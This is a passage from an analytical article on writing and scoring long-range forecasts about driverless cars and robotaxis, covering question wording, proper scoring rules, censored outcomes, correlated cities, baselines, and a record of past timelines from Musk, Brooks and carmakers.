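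Atwood names no outside judge, so he and Carmack will presumably have to agree on the answer. That may well work for a friendly bet in which a charity gets the money, but it would be a poor arrangement for strangers with $7 million at stake.

### Writing a better question

Forecasters could have avoided most of these disputes by specifying the data source, the place, the role of humans, the minimum scale and who would judge the outcome.

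The source has to measure what the question is about, which the production tracker in the Model 3 question did not do. The source also has to exist, and no public source could count all the rides covered by Manifold's *Tesla has more fully autonomous rides than Waymo in 2026?* The question counts any Tesla ride of a reasonable length in which nobody in the car operates the controls or watches the driving, including rides in privately owned cars. Read literally, that includes a ride to work during which the owner reads a book, although the law requires the owner to watch the road.

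Good Judgment Open's *In how many US metropolitan areas will Tesla operate a commercial ride-hailing* (2025) is a good model for defining places in a forecasting question. It uses the Bureau of Labor Statistics' definitions of metropolitan areas, gives a rule for areas that overlap, and counts separate zones in the same area as one. Grouping "2 or 3" into a single answer also helped. If Tesla operated only in Austin, San Francisco and San José, a disagreement over whether the last two were separate areas could not change the result.

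The criteria for judging a prediction should include separate rules for people in the driver's seat, in another seat, and working remotely. The rule for remote staff should distinguish advising the car from driving it. If a rule depends only on the SAE level, the judge still has to decide the hardest part, which is whether a car has reached that level. Reeves had hoped that government certification would settle whether Tesla's cars were at Level 4, but Texas DMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program* explains that in Texas the applicant certifies that its vehicles meet the requirements. Tesla certified its robotaxis as Level 4 on the day the state's new law took effect, and Juurikas points out that this is not a regulator's finding.

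Requiring a minimum number of riders or rides prevents a demonstration from counting as a service. Reeves required ten riders whom Tesla had not hand-picked, while another Manifold market required 10,000 rides. The 10,000-ride threshold is better evidence that a service works as a business, though ten riders can be enough to show that it is open to outsiders.

The judge should have no stake in the answer. Reeves had a position in his own market, had predicted in *We Regret To Inform You There Will Be No Tesla Robotaxis* that Tesla would not launch Level 4 cars that summer, and has friends at Waymo. He disclosed all this and changed his mind when the evidence shifted in Tesla's favour, so there is little reason to think he was unfair. But he acknowledges in *Is Tesla Still Faking It?* that he might seem to be moving the goalposts, and an outsider making the same rulings would have faced less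 suspicion. The same problem arises when forecasters mark their own work, as the roboticist Rodney Brooks does each January.

A question about California that follows these rules might read:

*Will passengers take an average of at least 1 million paid rides a week in California from July to September 2029, in cars with no employee aboard, according to company reports to the CPUC? Remote help of any kind is allowed. If the figures are not public by 31 March 2030, three named people with no financial interest in the companies will decide from other evidence.*

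Reaching the threshold from September 2026's level would take growth of about 41% a year. That is a little below the past year's 50%, so the question is a fair test. Because the figure is averaged over a quarter, a one-day power cut or a busy holiday would hardly affect the answer.

### What precise wording leaves out

That question would be easy to judge, but the answer wouldn't show whether the cars never need help or need it every few miles, which many people want to know. Excluding cars that need frequent help would require figures from every company, and the companies refused to give those figures to Markey. The question would also resolve as no if Waymo gave 990,000 rides a week, though for most purposes that would be as impressive as a million.

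Question writers may also choose subjects because they are easy to check. Good Judgment's organisers wanted questions that public sources could settle within a year. The number of times developers had copied Baidu's software met that requirement, but a developer can copy code without ever putting it in a car. The organisers counted three of the eight answers on autonomous vehicles as signs of progress, although none of the three showed that the public could take a driverless ride. These were the copies of Baidu's software, Waymo's launch for selected riders, and the end of a lawsuit.

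Good Judgment Open's question on Tesla has the same weakness. It produced a clear answer, but it counted the company's Californian service, in which an employee sat in the driver's seat. Reeves asked whether Tesla had caught up with Waymo's technology, which was closer to what people were arguing about, but he was still collecting evidence the following spring. A clear answer is more useful for settling a bet, but a city planner deciding how much parking to build would learn more from Reeves's question, even if the answer came late and was disputed.

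Publishing a question's rules beside its forecast would prevent some misunderstandings. A headline giving Waymo a 15% chance of a "driverless service open to the public" would have misled readers in 2018, however the question resolved. If the rules are too long to print, the title should at least include the most surprising one, such as "including rides for selected testers".

A writer can also ask several narrow questions about the same development. Tesla gave selected riders paid trips with an empty driver's seat in June 2025. It began offering rides to the public with no employee aboard in January 2026, and the whole Austin fleet seems to have been operating that way by August. Forecasters could have predicted a date for each step without agreeing on which one was the real launch.

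## Scoring forecasts that run for five to ten years

After a judge rules on a forecast, a scoring rule compares the ruling with the probability the forecaster stated. The Brier score is the squared gap between the probability f and the outcome x, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = (f − x)²

A perfect forecast scores 0 and a confident mistake scores 1. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. The logarithmic score depends only on the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome:

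log score = −ln(probability given to the outcome)

Lower is again better, and an answer of 50% always scores 0.69.

Both rules are proper. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a proper rule as one that gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they believe. Simpler rules can reward exaggeration. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a rule that awards points equal to the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. If the event is rolling a six with a fair die, which has a chance of about 17%, a forecaster who says 17% expects 0.72 points under this rule, while one who says 5% expects 0.80.

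The Brier score removes that temptation. If someone believes the chance is p but states f, their expected score is:

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The forecaster can't change p(1 − p), and the other term is zero only if f equals p.

The two rules score extreme mistakes differently. If an event happens after one forecaster gave it a 1% chance and another gave it 0.1%, their Brier scores are almost the same, 0.98 and 0.998, but their log scores are 4.6 and 6.9. A forecaster who gave it a 0% chance would have an infinite log score, so Metaculus doesn't accept probabilities below 0.1%.

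Neither scoring rule can correct a disputed ruling on whether an event happened. Good Judgment's crowd gave Waymo's 2018 launch a 15% chance, and the launch counted only because the question's rules accepted rides for selected testers. The crowd's final Brier score was (0.15 − 1)² = 0.72, nearly three times the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would have scored. If the rules had required a service open to everyone, the same forecast would have scored 0.15² = 0.02, an excellent score. That one ruling raised the crowd's average score across Good Judgment's eight questions on autonomous vehicles by 0.09.

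Forecasters who see such an ambiguity coming should forecast how the judge will rule. Suppose someone thinks that a launch has a 90% chance if testers count and a 10% chance if they don't, and that the judge is equally likely to choose either reading. Their best forecast is 50%, which scores 0.25 whether the question resolves yes or no, even if they know a great deal about the company's plans.

### Scoring a quantity

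The simplest score for a forecast of rides or market share is the absolute error, the distance between the forecast and the outcome. Forecasters get the best expected score by giving their median rather than their average. In the earlier example of a company whose growth might halt, the average was 10.8 million weekly rides and the median was 8 million, so a forecaster scored this way should answer 8 million.

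Asking forecasters for a mean but scoring it as a median, or the reverse, can give a worse forecaster the better score. Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026), in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, simulated the failure times of 10,000 products and compared five imaginary forecasters, not all of whom had the same information. When they scored the forecasters' means by absolute error, which suits medians, a forecaster who consistently predicted failures too early beat one who had the same information and the correct probabilities. When they scored medians instead, the better forecaster won.

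Quantile loss extends absolute error to other points in a forecast, such as the quartiles. For a forecast q that the outcome should fall below with probability α, the loss is:

- α × (outcome − q) if the outcome is above q
- (1 − α) × (q − outcome) if the outcome is at or below q

For an upper quartile, α is 0.75, so each point by which the outcome exceeds the forecast adds three times as much to the penalty as each point by which it falls short. This discourages forecasters from setting their upper quartile too low.

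The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) evaluates the whole forecast. For every value z, the forecast gives a probability that the share will be z or less, and the CRPS adds up the Brier scores of these probabilities across all z. It also equals twice the average quantile loss over all values of α, a formula that *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (2026) uses to estimate the score from a limited set of quantiles.

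That makes it possible to score FRI's panel roughly. Murphy and colleagues report forecasts of the driverless share of American ride-hailing in 2030. The typical lower quartile, median and upper quartile were 8%, 20% and 35% for experts, and 4%, 8% and 20% for superforecasters. Errors and scores below are in percentage points.

| Share in 2030 | Error of experts' median | Error of superforecasters' median | Experts' CRPS | Superforecasters' CRPS |
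|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15 | 3 | 11.5 | 3.7 |
| 15% | 5 | 7 | 6.2 | 5.0 |
| 25% | 5 | 17 | 6.2 | 11.7 |

If the share is 15%, the experts' median is closer, but the superforecasters have the better CRPS because their range is much narrower and still contains the outcome. The experts' median is closer from 14%, but their CRPS is better only if the share is above about 17%. The CRPS threshold could shift with a full set of quantiles, because the three used here leave out the tails.

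### Percentage points or ratios

A judge can measure the errors in the experts' forecast of 20% and Dan Mayland's forecast of 17.3% in percentage points or as the ratio of each forecast to the actual figure.

| Share in 2030 | 20%: points | 17.3%: points | 20%: factor | 17.3%: factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19.0 | 16.3 | 20 | 17.3 |
| 4.3% | 15.7 | 13.0 | 4.7 | 4.0 |
| 10% | 10.0 | 7.3 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
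| 19% | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.05 | 1.10 |
| 40% | 20.0 | 22.7 | 2.0 | 2.3 |

Mayland is closer than the experts only if the share is below about 18.6%. The choice of measure changes which forecast is closer only for outcomes between 18.60% and 18.65%, a range far too narrow to distinguish in estimates of the ride-hailing market. The two forecasts are so similar that the 2030 result will be weak evidence of who forecasts better.

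The choice of measure matters more for judging how bad a miss was. Outcomes of 10% and 40% both differ from the experts' median of 20% by a factor of two, but the error in percentage points is twice as large for 40%. Outcomes of 1% and 39% are both 19 points from the median, but the forecast would be 20 times too high in the first case and about half the actual share in the second. A city estimating robotaxi traffic might care about points, while an investor in a fleet would probably care more about ratios.

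When forecasts are further apart, the choice of measure can also change which one scores better. If the share is 13%, the superforecasters' 8% is closer than the experts' 20% in points (5 against 7), but the experts are closer in ratio (1.54 against 1.63). Averaging errors in points also gives most of the weight to forecasts for later years. A forecast of 2% for 2027 misses by one point if the actual share is 1%, while a forecast of 20% for 2030 misses by ten points if the actual share is 10%, though both forecasts are double the actual share.

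The median is the best forecast under both measures, because taking logarithms, which turns ratios into differences, doesn't change the order of the outcomes. Forecasters therefore don't need to know which measure a judge prefers. But the judge should choose one before the results arrive, because a later choice could favour one side.

### Dates that have not arrived

Forecasts of dates are harder to score because the event may not have happened when the forecast is judged. Statisticians call such cases right-censored, meaning the judge knows only that the date is later than today.

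Scoring only the forecasts that have been resolved favours optimists, because a launch can be confirmed early but a failure can't be confirmed until the deadline. Suppose forecasters consider 100 possible city launches, each with a 50% chance of happening within ten years, and the launches that do happen are spread evenly over the decade. After five years, about 25 have happened and the other 75 are unresolved. On those 25 alone, someone who gave every city a 90% chance has a Brier score of 0.01 (lower is better), while someone who correctly said 50% has 0.25. After ten years, with 50 launches and 50 failures, the optimist's score is 0.41 and the accurate forecaster's is still 0.25.

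Taggart and colleagues found the same problem in their simulation. After four months, only 21% of the products had failed, and the forecaster who always predicted failure too early scored best of the five on those products.

Their solution is to score every case, but only on what forecasters claimed about the period up to now. For a median date, the judge replaces any date in the future, whether a forecast or an outcome, with today's date. Suppose three people give 2028, 2040 and 2060 as their median dates for the first sale of a Level 5 car, and nobody has sold one by 2032. The first person's error so far is four years. The other two have no error yet, so they get the same score.

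If a forecast gives probabilities for several dates, a judge can score the early ones without waiting for the last. The earlier example gave a 30% chance that driverless cars would drive a tenth of American miles by 2035, 45% by 2040 and 55% by 2050. If that hasn't happened by 2041, the forecaster scores 0.09 for 2035 and 0.20 for 2040, and the 2050 forecast stays open. This method works even for a forecaster who thinks the event will probably never happen. An average date can't be scored this way, because two forecasters can agree completely about the years up to 2041 and still have different averages.

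Early rankings can also reverse. At six months in the simulation, a forecaster who consistently predicted failures too late scored better than an unbiased one with less information, but by twelve months the unbiased forecaster had the better score.

Online platforms face a related problem with questions such as "Will Waymo give a million rides in a single week before 2030?" The answer could become yes on any day, but it can't become no until 2030. If a platform averaged scores only up to the day the question resolved, forecasters could gain by answering nearly 100% at first and lowering their answer later. Metaculus prevents this by including a score of zero for each remaining day in the average.

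These methods assume that the judge knows when the observations end. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (2026) extends proper scoring to cut-offs that vary unpredictably from case to case, as they do when patients leave a medical study. For robotaxis, the cut-off might come when a company stops publishing its ride figures. If companies stop mainly when growth disappoints, a judge who treated the cut-off as random would score optimistic forecasts too favorably.

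### Twenty cities, two outcomes

Forecasters can make many predictions about driverless cars, but the outcomes tend to be correlated because the same company may run the same software in every city, with money from the same investors. Waymo's freeway halt in November 2026, for example, would have affected forecasts about freeway service in several cities at once.

If every pair among n outcomes has the same correlation ρ, they carry as much information about a forecaster's average accuracy as this many independent outcomes:

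n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Suppose someone gives each of 20 cities a 70% chance of having a public driverless service by 2031. If the correlation between cities' outcomes is 0.5, an illustrative figure, the 20 outcomes provide as much evidence about the forecast as 20 ÷ (1 + 19 × 0.5) = 1.9 independent ones. Adding cities hardly helps, since even a thousand would be equivalent to only about two independent ones. If the correlation were 0.1, the 20 cities would be equivalent to about seven.

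So few outcomes can't show whether the forecaster is well calibrated. If the 70% forecast is right and the cities are independent, between 10 and 18 of the 20 will usually have a service. With 1.9 effective outcomes, the standard deviation of the share of cities with a service is √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 1.9), or 33 percentage points. A result of 4 cities out of 20 would be only one and a half standard deviations below the forecast, and all 20 would be less than one above it. Even if the outcomes were independent, it would take about 84 of them for a ten-point error in a 70% forecast to equal two standard deviations.

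Metaculus gives strongly correlated questions less weight in its tournaments. When Taggart and colleagues compared two systems for forecasting floods at eight places on connected rivers, they averaged the eight scores at each forecast time before testing the difference between the systems. A judge of robotaxi forecasts could likewise average the scores for 20 cities into one. That would avoid false precision, but the forecaster would still need results from other subjects or other decades to show skill.

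### What a good score has to beat

A low Brier score may only mean that the questions were easy, so a judge needs a baseline, a simple method that anyone could have used. One baseline is that nothing changes, and another is that the recent trend continues. The comparison is often expressed as:

skill = 1 − forecaster's error ÷ baseline's error

A skill of 1 is perfect, 0 matches the baseline, and a negative figure is worse than the baseline.

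For a quantity that is growing quickly, a no-change forecast is a weak baseline when errors are measured as ratios, but it can be a strong one when they are measured in percentage points. If the driverless share of ride-hailing reached 10% in 2030, a no-change forecast from FRI's starting figure of 0.27% would miss by 9.7 points, slightly less than the experts' 10. Mayland's skill would be 0.25, and the experts' would be just below zero. As a ratio, however, the no-change forecast would be too low by a factor of 37, while the experts' forecast would be too high by a factor of two.

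A trend is a harder baseline to beat, but the scorer has to choose which trend to use. Mayland's forecast extended a yearly doubling, so against that baseline his skill would be zero whatever happened. Waymo's rides had grown fivefold in the eleven months to April 2025, and extending that rate would have put the share above 100% in early 2028. Mayland used judgment in choosing the slower rate, which a baseline chosen afterward could hide.

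On 22 December 2022, Metaculus opened a question on whether an ordinary person would be able to take a self-driving taxi from Oakland to San Francisco at rush hour on 1 January 2024. The question, which drew 107 forecasters and resolved as no, is a good example of an easy one. The final community forecast was 1%, which has a Brier score of 0.0001.

Metaculus gave the community a baseline score of 82.2, on a scale where always answering 50% earns 0 and a perfect forecast earns 100. The platform averages scores over a question's lifetime, so a forecast of about 12% held for the whole year would have earned the same score. The peer score, which compares the community with individual forecasters, was only 11.2. Nearly everyone had seen that the answer was probably no, so doing better than a constant 50% forecast took little skill.

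The question tested whether forecasters knew how much could change in a year, so the result also doesn't distinguish between people who disagree about the longer term. In late 2022, someone who thought driverless taxis would never work and someone who expected them in every large city by 2032 could both have answered 1%.

Even over a long series of such questions, a forecaster can score well and still miss the change that matters. Suppose Metaculus asked about the same route every year for ten years, and the service arrived in the tenth. Someone who answered 1% every time would have an average Brier score of 0.098, far better than the 0.25 they would get by answering 50% every time. Someone who answered 10% every time would do only slightly better, at 0.090. The log score separates the two forecasters more clearly, at 0.47 for the first and 0.33 for the second.

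### Why old forecasts are hard to learn from

Luke Muehlhauser concluded in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, written for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, that there was little to learn from past forecasts of ten years or more. This limits their use as an alternative if one-year questions are a poor guide, even though the outcomes of forecasts from decades ago are known.

Many past forecasts were too vague to judge. In 1964, forecasters predicted that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but they set no standard of reliability. Other forecasts were precise but hard to check. A 1967 forecast gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but the researchers who checked it found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted only people aged 15 and over.

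Forecasters also seldom stated how confident they were. If half of someone's forecasts come true, that is a good result at 50% confidence and a terrible one at 90%. Most exercises had no baseline, and nobody seems to have planned to check the results, so forecasters had little reason to try hard. Even where one method did better than another, the studies were rarely designed to show why.

Muehlhauser commissioned a new study, meant to collect at least 400 old forecasts, and then found serious flaws in its scoring. The researchers had treated every forecast as a prediction of when something would first happen. A 1975 forecast described the antennas that deep-space stations would have in 1985. The researchers marked it wrong by 13 years because the stations already had them in 1972. A 1978 forecast was that 55.2% of working-age Canadian women would have jobs in 1990. The actual figure was 58.5%,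 but the researchers counted the forecast as a failure because employment had reached 55% in 1985.

The same confusion could affect driverless forecasts. If the driverless share of ride-hailing reaches 20% in 2028 and 35% in 2030, the experts' median of 20% for 2030 will be 15 points too low. A judge who treated it as a forecast of when the share would first reach 20% would call it two years too late. Both are fair descriptions, but only the error in points matches the question FRI asked.

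### Forecasts made in 1988 and 1997

Muehlhauser hoped to learn more from 25-year forecasts, soon to come due, that Philip Tetlock had collected for *Expert Political Judgment*. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues have since scored them in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, and credit Muehlhauser with prompting the work.

Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would openly declare a tested nuclear weapon within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also made forecasts about 40 possible secessions and border changes. The researchers compared specialists in each subject with other well-informed forecasters. There were four specialists in 1988, and in 1997 there were eleven on nuclear weapons and nine on borders.

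One baseline always predicted no change. The other gave every case the same probability of change, equal to the actual frequency of change over the period, which nobody could have known in advance.

| Forecast | Cases that changed | No change: Brier | Known frequency: Brier | Specialists: Brier | Others: Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear, 10 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
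| Nuclear, 25 years | 12% | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The nuclear specialists did well even at 25 years. On average they gave a 72% chance to countries that went on to declare nuclear weapons and 9% to those that didn't, compared with 52% and 13% for the other forecasters. Specialists in borders had no advantage. On border questions, everyone's lead over the known-frequency baseline shrank from about a third at five and ten years to about an eighth at 25.

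With dozens of questions, disputed rulings mattered much less than in the Waymo example. When the researchers changed one debatable ruling, on the China-India border, the 25-year border score rose from 0.15 to 0.17. Treating India as a declared nuclear power ten years earlier made no visible difference to the five-year scores.

The evidence that nuclear specialists forecast better is still thin. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed status. Pakistan and North Korea counted in both surveys, and the same tests counted again at longer horizons. The researchers' main comparison treats 126 combinations of candidate, survey and horizon as separate results, so it probably overstates how certain the specialists' advantage is. Forecasters also had to answer in multiples of 10%, and 65% of their answers were 0.

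Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that they chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, and that they cannot settle whether long-range forecasting works in general. Their results do count against the view that nobody can forecast anything 25 years ahead. But a driverless service that might grow sixtyfold in six years is very different from national borders, for which a forecast of no change is usually right.

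The study also shows that forecasters can score well by luck. In 1997 nuclear specialists gave a 5% chance of nuclear war within ten years, and the other forecasters gave 13%. The specialists scored better because there was no war. If there had been one, they would have scored worse, with an average log score of 3.21 against 2.63 for the others (lower is better). The researchers therefore recommend log scores for rare disasters. A robotaxi forecaster who ignores the risk of a nationwide shutdown will likewise score well in every year without one.

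### Scoring before the final outcome

Someone who must decide now whom to trust can't wait until 2031 to score a forecast for 2030, but milestones can be scored earlier. FRI's median forecasts for 2027 are 7.3% from the experts and 2.2% from Mayland. If the share averages 1.2% in 2027, as it would if rides doubled over the year, Mayland's forecast will be 1.8 times the actual share and the experts' will be six times the actual share.

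That would be a fair test of the 2027 forecasts but a weak guide to the 2030 ones. The experts expected growth to slow to about 40% a year after 2027. If the share were 1.2% in 2027, it would have to grow by a factor of 2.4 a year to reach Mayland's 17.3% in 2030, and by 2.6 a year to reach the experts' 20%. The milestone would show whose path had been better up to 2027, but both 2030 forecasts would be almost equally hard to reach.

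A milestone is most useful when the forecaster says in advance how much it should change the longer forecast. For example, Mayland could have said that a 2027 share below 1.5% would lower his 2030 median to 8%. Judges could then check whether he followed his rule. Milestones on other subjects are less informative. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, results on AI benchmarks in late 2025 had exceeded most forecasters' near-term expectations, but the panel's experts seem to have been too optimistic about driverless taxis.

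Another way to score forecasts early is to use other people's opinions in place of the outcome. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), propose reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say. They designed it for questions about human extinction and similar risks, where outcomes come too late or not at all. The method gives quick feedback and encourages people to understand opposing arguments.

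The weakness of reciprocal scoring is that the group whose median forecasters try to predict may be wrong. Someone who had guessed the experts' median forecast for 2027 exactly would have had a perfect score, although that median now looks far too high. Robotaxi rides can be counted, so there is little reason to accept that risk when scoring forecasts of them.

Later opinion is more useful where nobody can measure the outcome directly. Muehlhauser suggests naming judges in advance and forecasting their verdict. Metaculus did this for a question on whether a disputed energy technology worked, with three physicists to settle any disagreement. Such a panel could decide whether robotaxis had become "a normal way to travel" by 2035. The forecaster would then have to predict the judges' standards as well as the state of the industry.

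Readers can also mistake a forecast of opinion for a forecast of events. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI) experts expected 23% of the panel to choose the "rapid" scenario for AI at the end of 2030. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum said a major flaw in FRI's (2025) report was that it presented such figures as the probability of each scenario. The blogger Wladawsky-Berger (2025) described the result as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But an expert who was sure that progress would be moderate would also have answered 23% if they expected 23% of the panel to call it rapid.

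## The record of past timelines

Most public timelines for driverless cars gave a date but no probability, so they cannot be given a Brier score and can only be compared with what happened. Most came from insiders, many of whom ran the companies building the cars and knew more about the technology than almost anyone else.

### What companies and officials promised

| Who and when | Claim | Deadline | What happened |
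|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google, September 2012 | Ordinary people would experience driverless cars within a number of years you could "count on one hand" | 2017 | Public driverless rides began in October 2020 |
| Nissan, August 2013 | Several models with autonomous driving on sale | 2020 | None that could do without a driver |
| Chris Urmson, Google, March 2015 | His team would make sure his 11-year-old son never needed a driving licence | About late 2019 | No driverless service was open to the public |
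| Anthony Foxx, US transport secretary, September 2015 | Driverless cars in use all over the world | 2025 | Services in some cities, mainly American and Chinese |
| Ford, August 2016 | A high-volume Level 4 car in a ride-hailing service | 2021 | None, and Ford stopped funding Argo AI in 2022 |
| John Zimmer, Lyft, September 2016 | Most Lyft rides in autonomous cars | 2021 | Almost none, and Lyft sold its self-driving unit that year |
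| John Zimmer, Lyft, September 2016 | Private car ownership all but over in major US cities | 2025 | Car ownership remains normal in most of them |
| Honda, June 2017 | Level 3 driving on motorways | 2020 | 100 cars for lease in Japan from March 2021 |
| Honda, June 2017 | Level 4 in personal cars | 2025 | None |
| General Motors, November 2017 | Driverless taxis at scale in dense cities | 2019 | Cruise opened a small service in San Francisco in 2022 |
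| Waymo, March 2018 | Up to 20,000 Jaguars, enough for a million trips a day | About 2022 | Just over half a million trips a week in November 2026 |
| Mary Barra, General Motors, January 2022 | A driverless car for private buyers | Mid-2020s | None |

Ford's claim was among the easiest to judge because it specified the SAE level, the type of service and the year, and it was wrong on all three. Jim Hackett, then Ford's chief executive, admitted in April 2019 that the company had overestimated how soon autonomous vehicles would arrive.

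Brin's claim is harder to judge because it depends on what counts as experiencing a driverless car. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, began giving rides to selected Phoenix families in April 2017 with an employee at the wheel. Brin was right with a few months to spare if those rides count, and three years late if the car has to be driverless, which is still one of the smaller errors in the table. Foxx's forecast depends on the phrase "all over the world". Driverless cars did carry the public on two continents in 2025, but few people would say that qualifies.

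Honda came closest with its Level 3 forecast, although the Level 4 half of its plan failed like everyone else's. The Japanese government approved its Level 3 system in November 2020, and the first customers could lease a car about nine weeks after the deadline. Mercedes-Benz also came close. It promised a Level 3 system for the second half of 2021 and put it on sale in Germany in May 2022. Both companies had promised less than Ford. Honda's system worked only in slow motorway traffic, with a driver ready to take over, and the company could limit its risk by leasing just 100 cars.

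In 2018, Waymo hoped to have 20,000 vehicles by around 2022. Its reported goal is now to reach that number by the end of 2027.

### Musk's deadlines, 2015 to 2026

No executive has given more dates than Elon Musk. The table gives a selection, including two that he met.

| When | Claim | Deadline | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | "Complete autonomy" | About December 2017 | Missed |
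| October 2016 | A drive from Los Angeles to New York without anyone touching the controls | End of 2017 | Missed, then promised again for 2018 and missed |
| April 2019 | More than a million Tesla robotaxis | 2020 | None |
| July 2020 | The basic functions of Level 5 | End of 2020 | Missed |
| July 2023 | Full self-driving at Level 4 or 5 | End of 2023 | Missed |
| January 2025 | A paid unsupervised service in Austin | June 2025 | Launched with monitors; first public rides without them in January 2026 |
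| May 2025 | Hundreds of thousands of self-driving Teslas | End of 2026 | 1,507 on the Texas register in November 2026 |
| June 2025 | A new Tesla drives itself from the factory to its buyer | 28 June 2025 | Met, with a trip of about 15 miles |
| July 2025 | Robotaxis for half the US population | End of 2025 | Two areas, with employees in the cars |
| January 2026 | Start of Cybercab production | April 2026 | Met, at a very slow rate |
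| January 2026 | Driverless cars in a quarter to half of the United States | End of 2026 | Eight cities in Texas and Florida by November |
| December 2026 | Driverless operation "everywhere on Earth" | End of 2027 | Open |

Gambrell and Condon report the May 2025 claim in *Musk vows to put hundreds of thousands of self-driving Teslas*. The deadline for the January 2026 claim is still a few weeks away, but Tesla would have to expand far beyond its present territory to meet it. Texas and Florida have about 16% of the country's people, so Tesla would fall short of a quarter even if it served everyone in both states.

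Musk's deadlines have become shorter but no more reliable. In 2015 they were two or three years away. Since 2018 nearly all of them have been for the year in which he was speaking or the next one. His date for cars that drive themselves anywhere has slipped by about a year for every year that passed, whereas a forecaster who is merely late should eventually be right, because each new date is closer to the event.

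In 2019, Musk forecast a million robotaxis because he expected a software update to turn cars that Tesla's customers already owned into taxis. The roboticist Brooks (2020) was skeptical, and he and the investor Kai-Fu Lee agreed to eat every such Tesla robotaxi on the road at the end of 2020. Tesla had enough cars, or nearly enough, but the software was not good enough, so the result was zero robotaxis instead of, say, 300,000. A forecast that depends on a single change like this is likely to be either roughly right or completely wrong.

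Tesla's language had changed by the summer of 2026. Reuters' *Tesla’s once-bullish tone on robotaxis shifts* (2026) contrasts Musk's earlier description of the technology as "a general solution that works anywhere" with the July earnings call, where executives discussed how regulations differed from city to city. By then, paying customers had travelled 2.5 million miles in Tesla's robotaxis, with a monitor in the car for 85% of those miles.

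Musk's critics have made mistakes too. In May 2026 he said that unsupervised driving would "probably be widespread in the US by the end of this year". Electrek's *Musk says Tesla unsupervised FSD will be ‘widespread’ in the US* (2026) objected that Tesla had about 30 unsupervised cars in three Texas cities and had shown no evidence that it could expand fast enough. Six months later, Tesla had about 50 times as many on the Texas register, though some may not have been carrying passengers. Musk's forecast will very probably still be wrong, because two states are not "widespread", but someone who extended Tesla's growth from the spring would have underestimated the fleet by more than a factor of ten.

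The newest prediction is unusual because it comes with a probability. In *Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere*, Ehsan (2026) reports that Musk told shareholders on 3 December he was 99% confident of unsupervised driving everywhere in 2027. If the prediction fails, its Brier score will be 0.98, on a scale where 0 is best and 1 is worst.

Anyone judging the forecast would first have to decide what "work" means. If the software only has to be capable of driving anywhere, nobody can test it in countries that forbid it. If people must be able to ride, every government would have to allow it within 13 months. Ehsan reports that Tesla's supervised software, which needs an attentive driver, had approval in nine of the 27 European Union countries. At the same meeting, Musk was much more careful about selling Cybercabs to the public and said he expected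 Tesla to keep most of them.

### Brooks's list of twenty

In his annual scorecard, Brooks reprints his list of 20 predictions by industry executives. Eighteen of them were due by the end of 2025. In January 2026 he judged that none had come true, even late.

Brooks explained in 2020 that he had copied the predictions from a web page as it stood on 27 March 2017, leaving out a couple at the end because they did not fit on the slide. This is a strength of the list, because nobody could have picked the predictions for having failed. Most lists of bad predictions are compiled after it is known which ones look foolish.

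The list still doesn't represent all forecasts. It came from a page that collected announcements of when driverless cars would arrive, so it left out executives who declined to name a year or who privately expected 2040. It also reflects a single moment in early 2017, when carmakers were already competing to announce dates and a company that had said nothing risked looking behind.

The rulings also depend on Brooks's judgment. For example, Daimler's chairman predicted in 2014 that fully autonomous vehicles could be ready by 2025. In 2025, Waymo was giving hundreds of thousands of driverless rides a week. A lenient judge might accept that as "ready", at least if the claim was about the industry rather than Daimler's own cars. Brooks would not, because Waymo's cars rely on remote staff.

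Even if every ruling is right, the 18 misses are weaker evidence than they seem, because the executives faced the same technical problem and many of them probably took their dates from one another. If each had given a fair median, a date with an even chance of being met, and the outcomes were independent, the chance of missing all 18 would be 1 in 262,144. With the correlation of 0.5 used earlier for cities, however, 18 outcomes are worth about two independent ones, and two even-chance forecasts both fail a quarter of the time. The list is good evidence that the industry was badly wrong between about 2014 and 2017, but much weaker evidence of how wrong executives usually are.

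### Brooks's own forecasts

Brooks published his own predictions on 1 January 2018 and has promised to review them every year until 2050. Most take the form "no earlier than" a given year, and a few also have a "by" date.

| Forecast of January 2018 | No earlier than | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours in a major US city | 2021 | Cruise opened to the public in San Francisco in 2022 |
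| A lane where driverless cars communicate and travel fast and close together | 2024 | Brooks found no plans for one |
| Driverless taxis in ten major US cities | 2025 | Waymo reached ten in February 2026 |
| A major city bans parking and human drivers from a sizeable area | 2027 (and by 2031) | None |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | About 20 |
| Driverless taxis with free choice of pick-up and drop-off in a major US city | 2032 | Waymo in San Francisco by 2024, on an ordinary reading |
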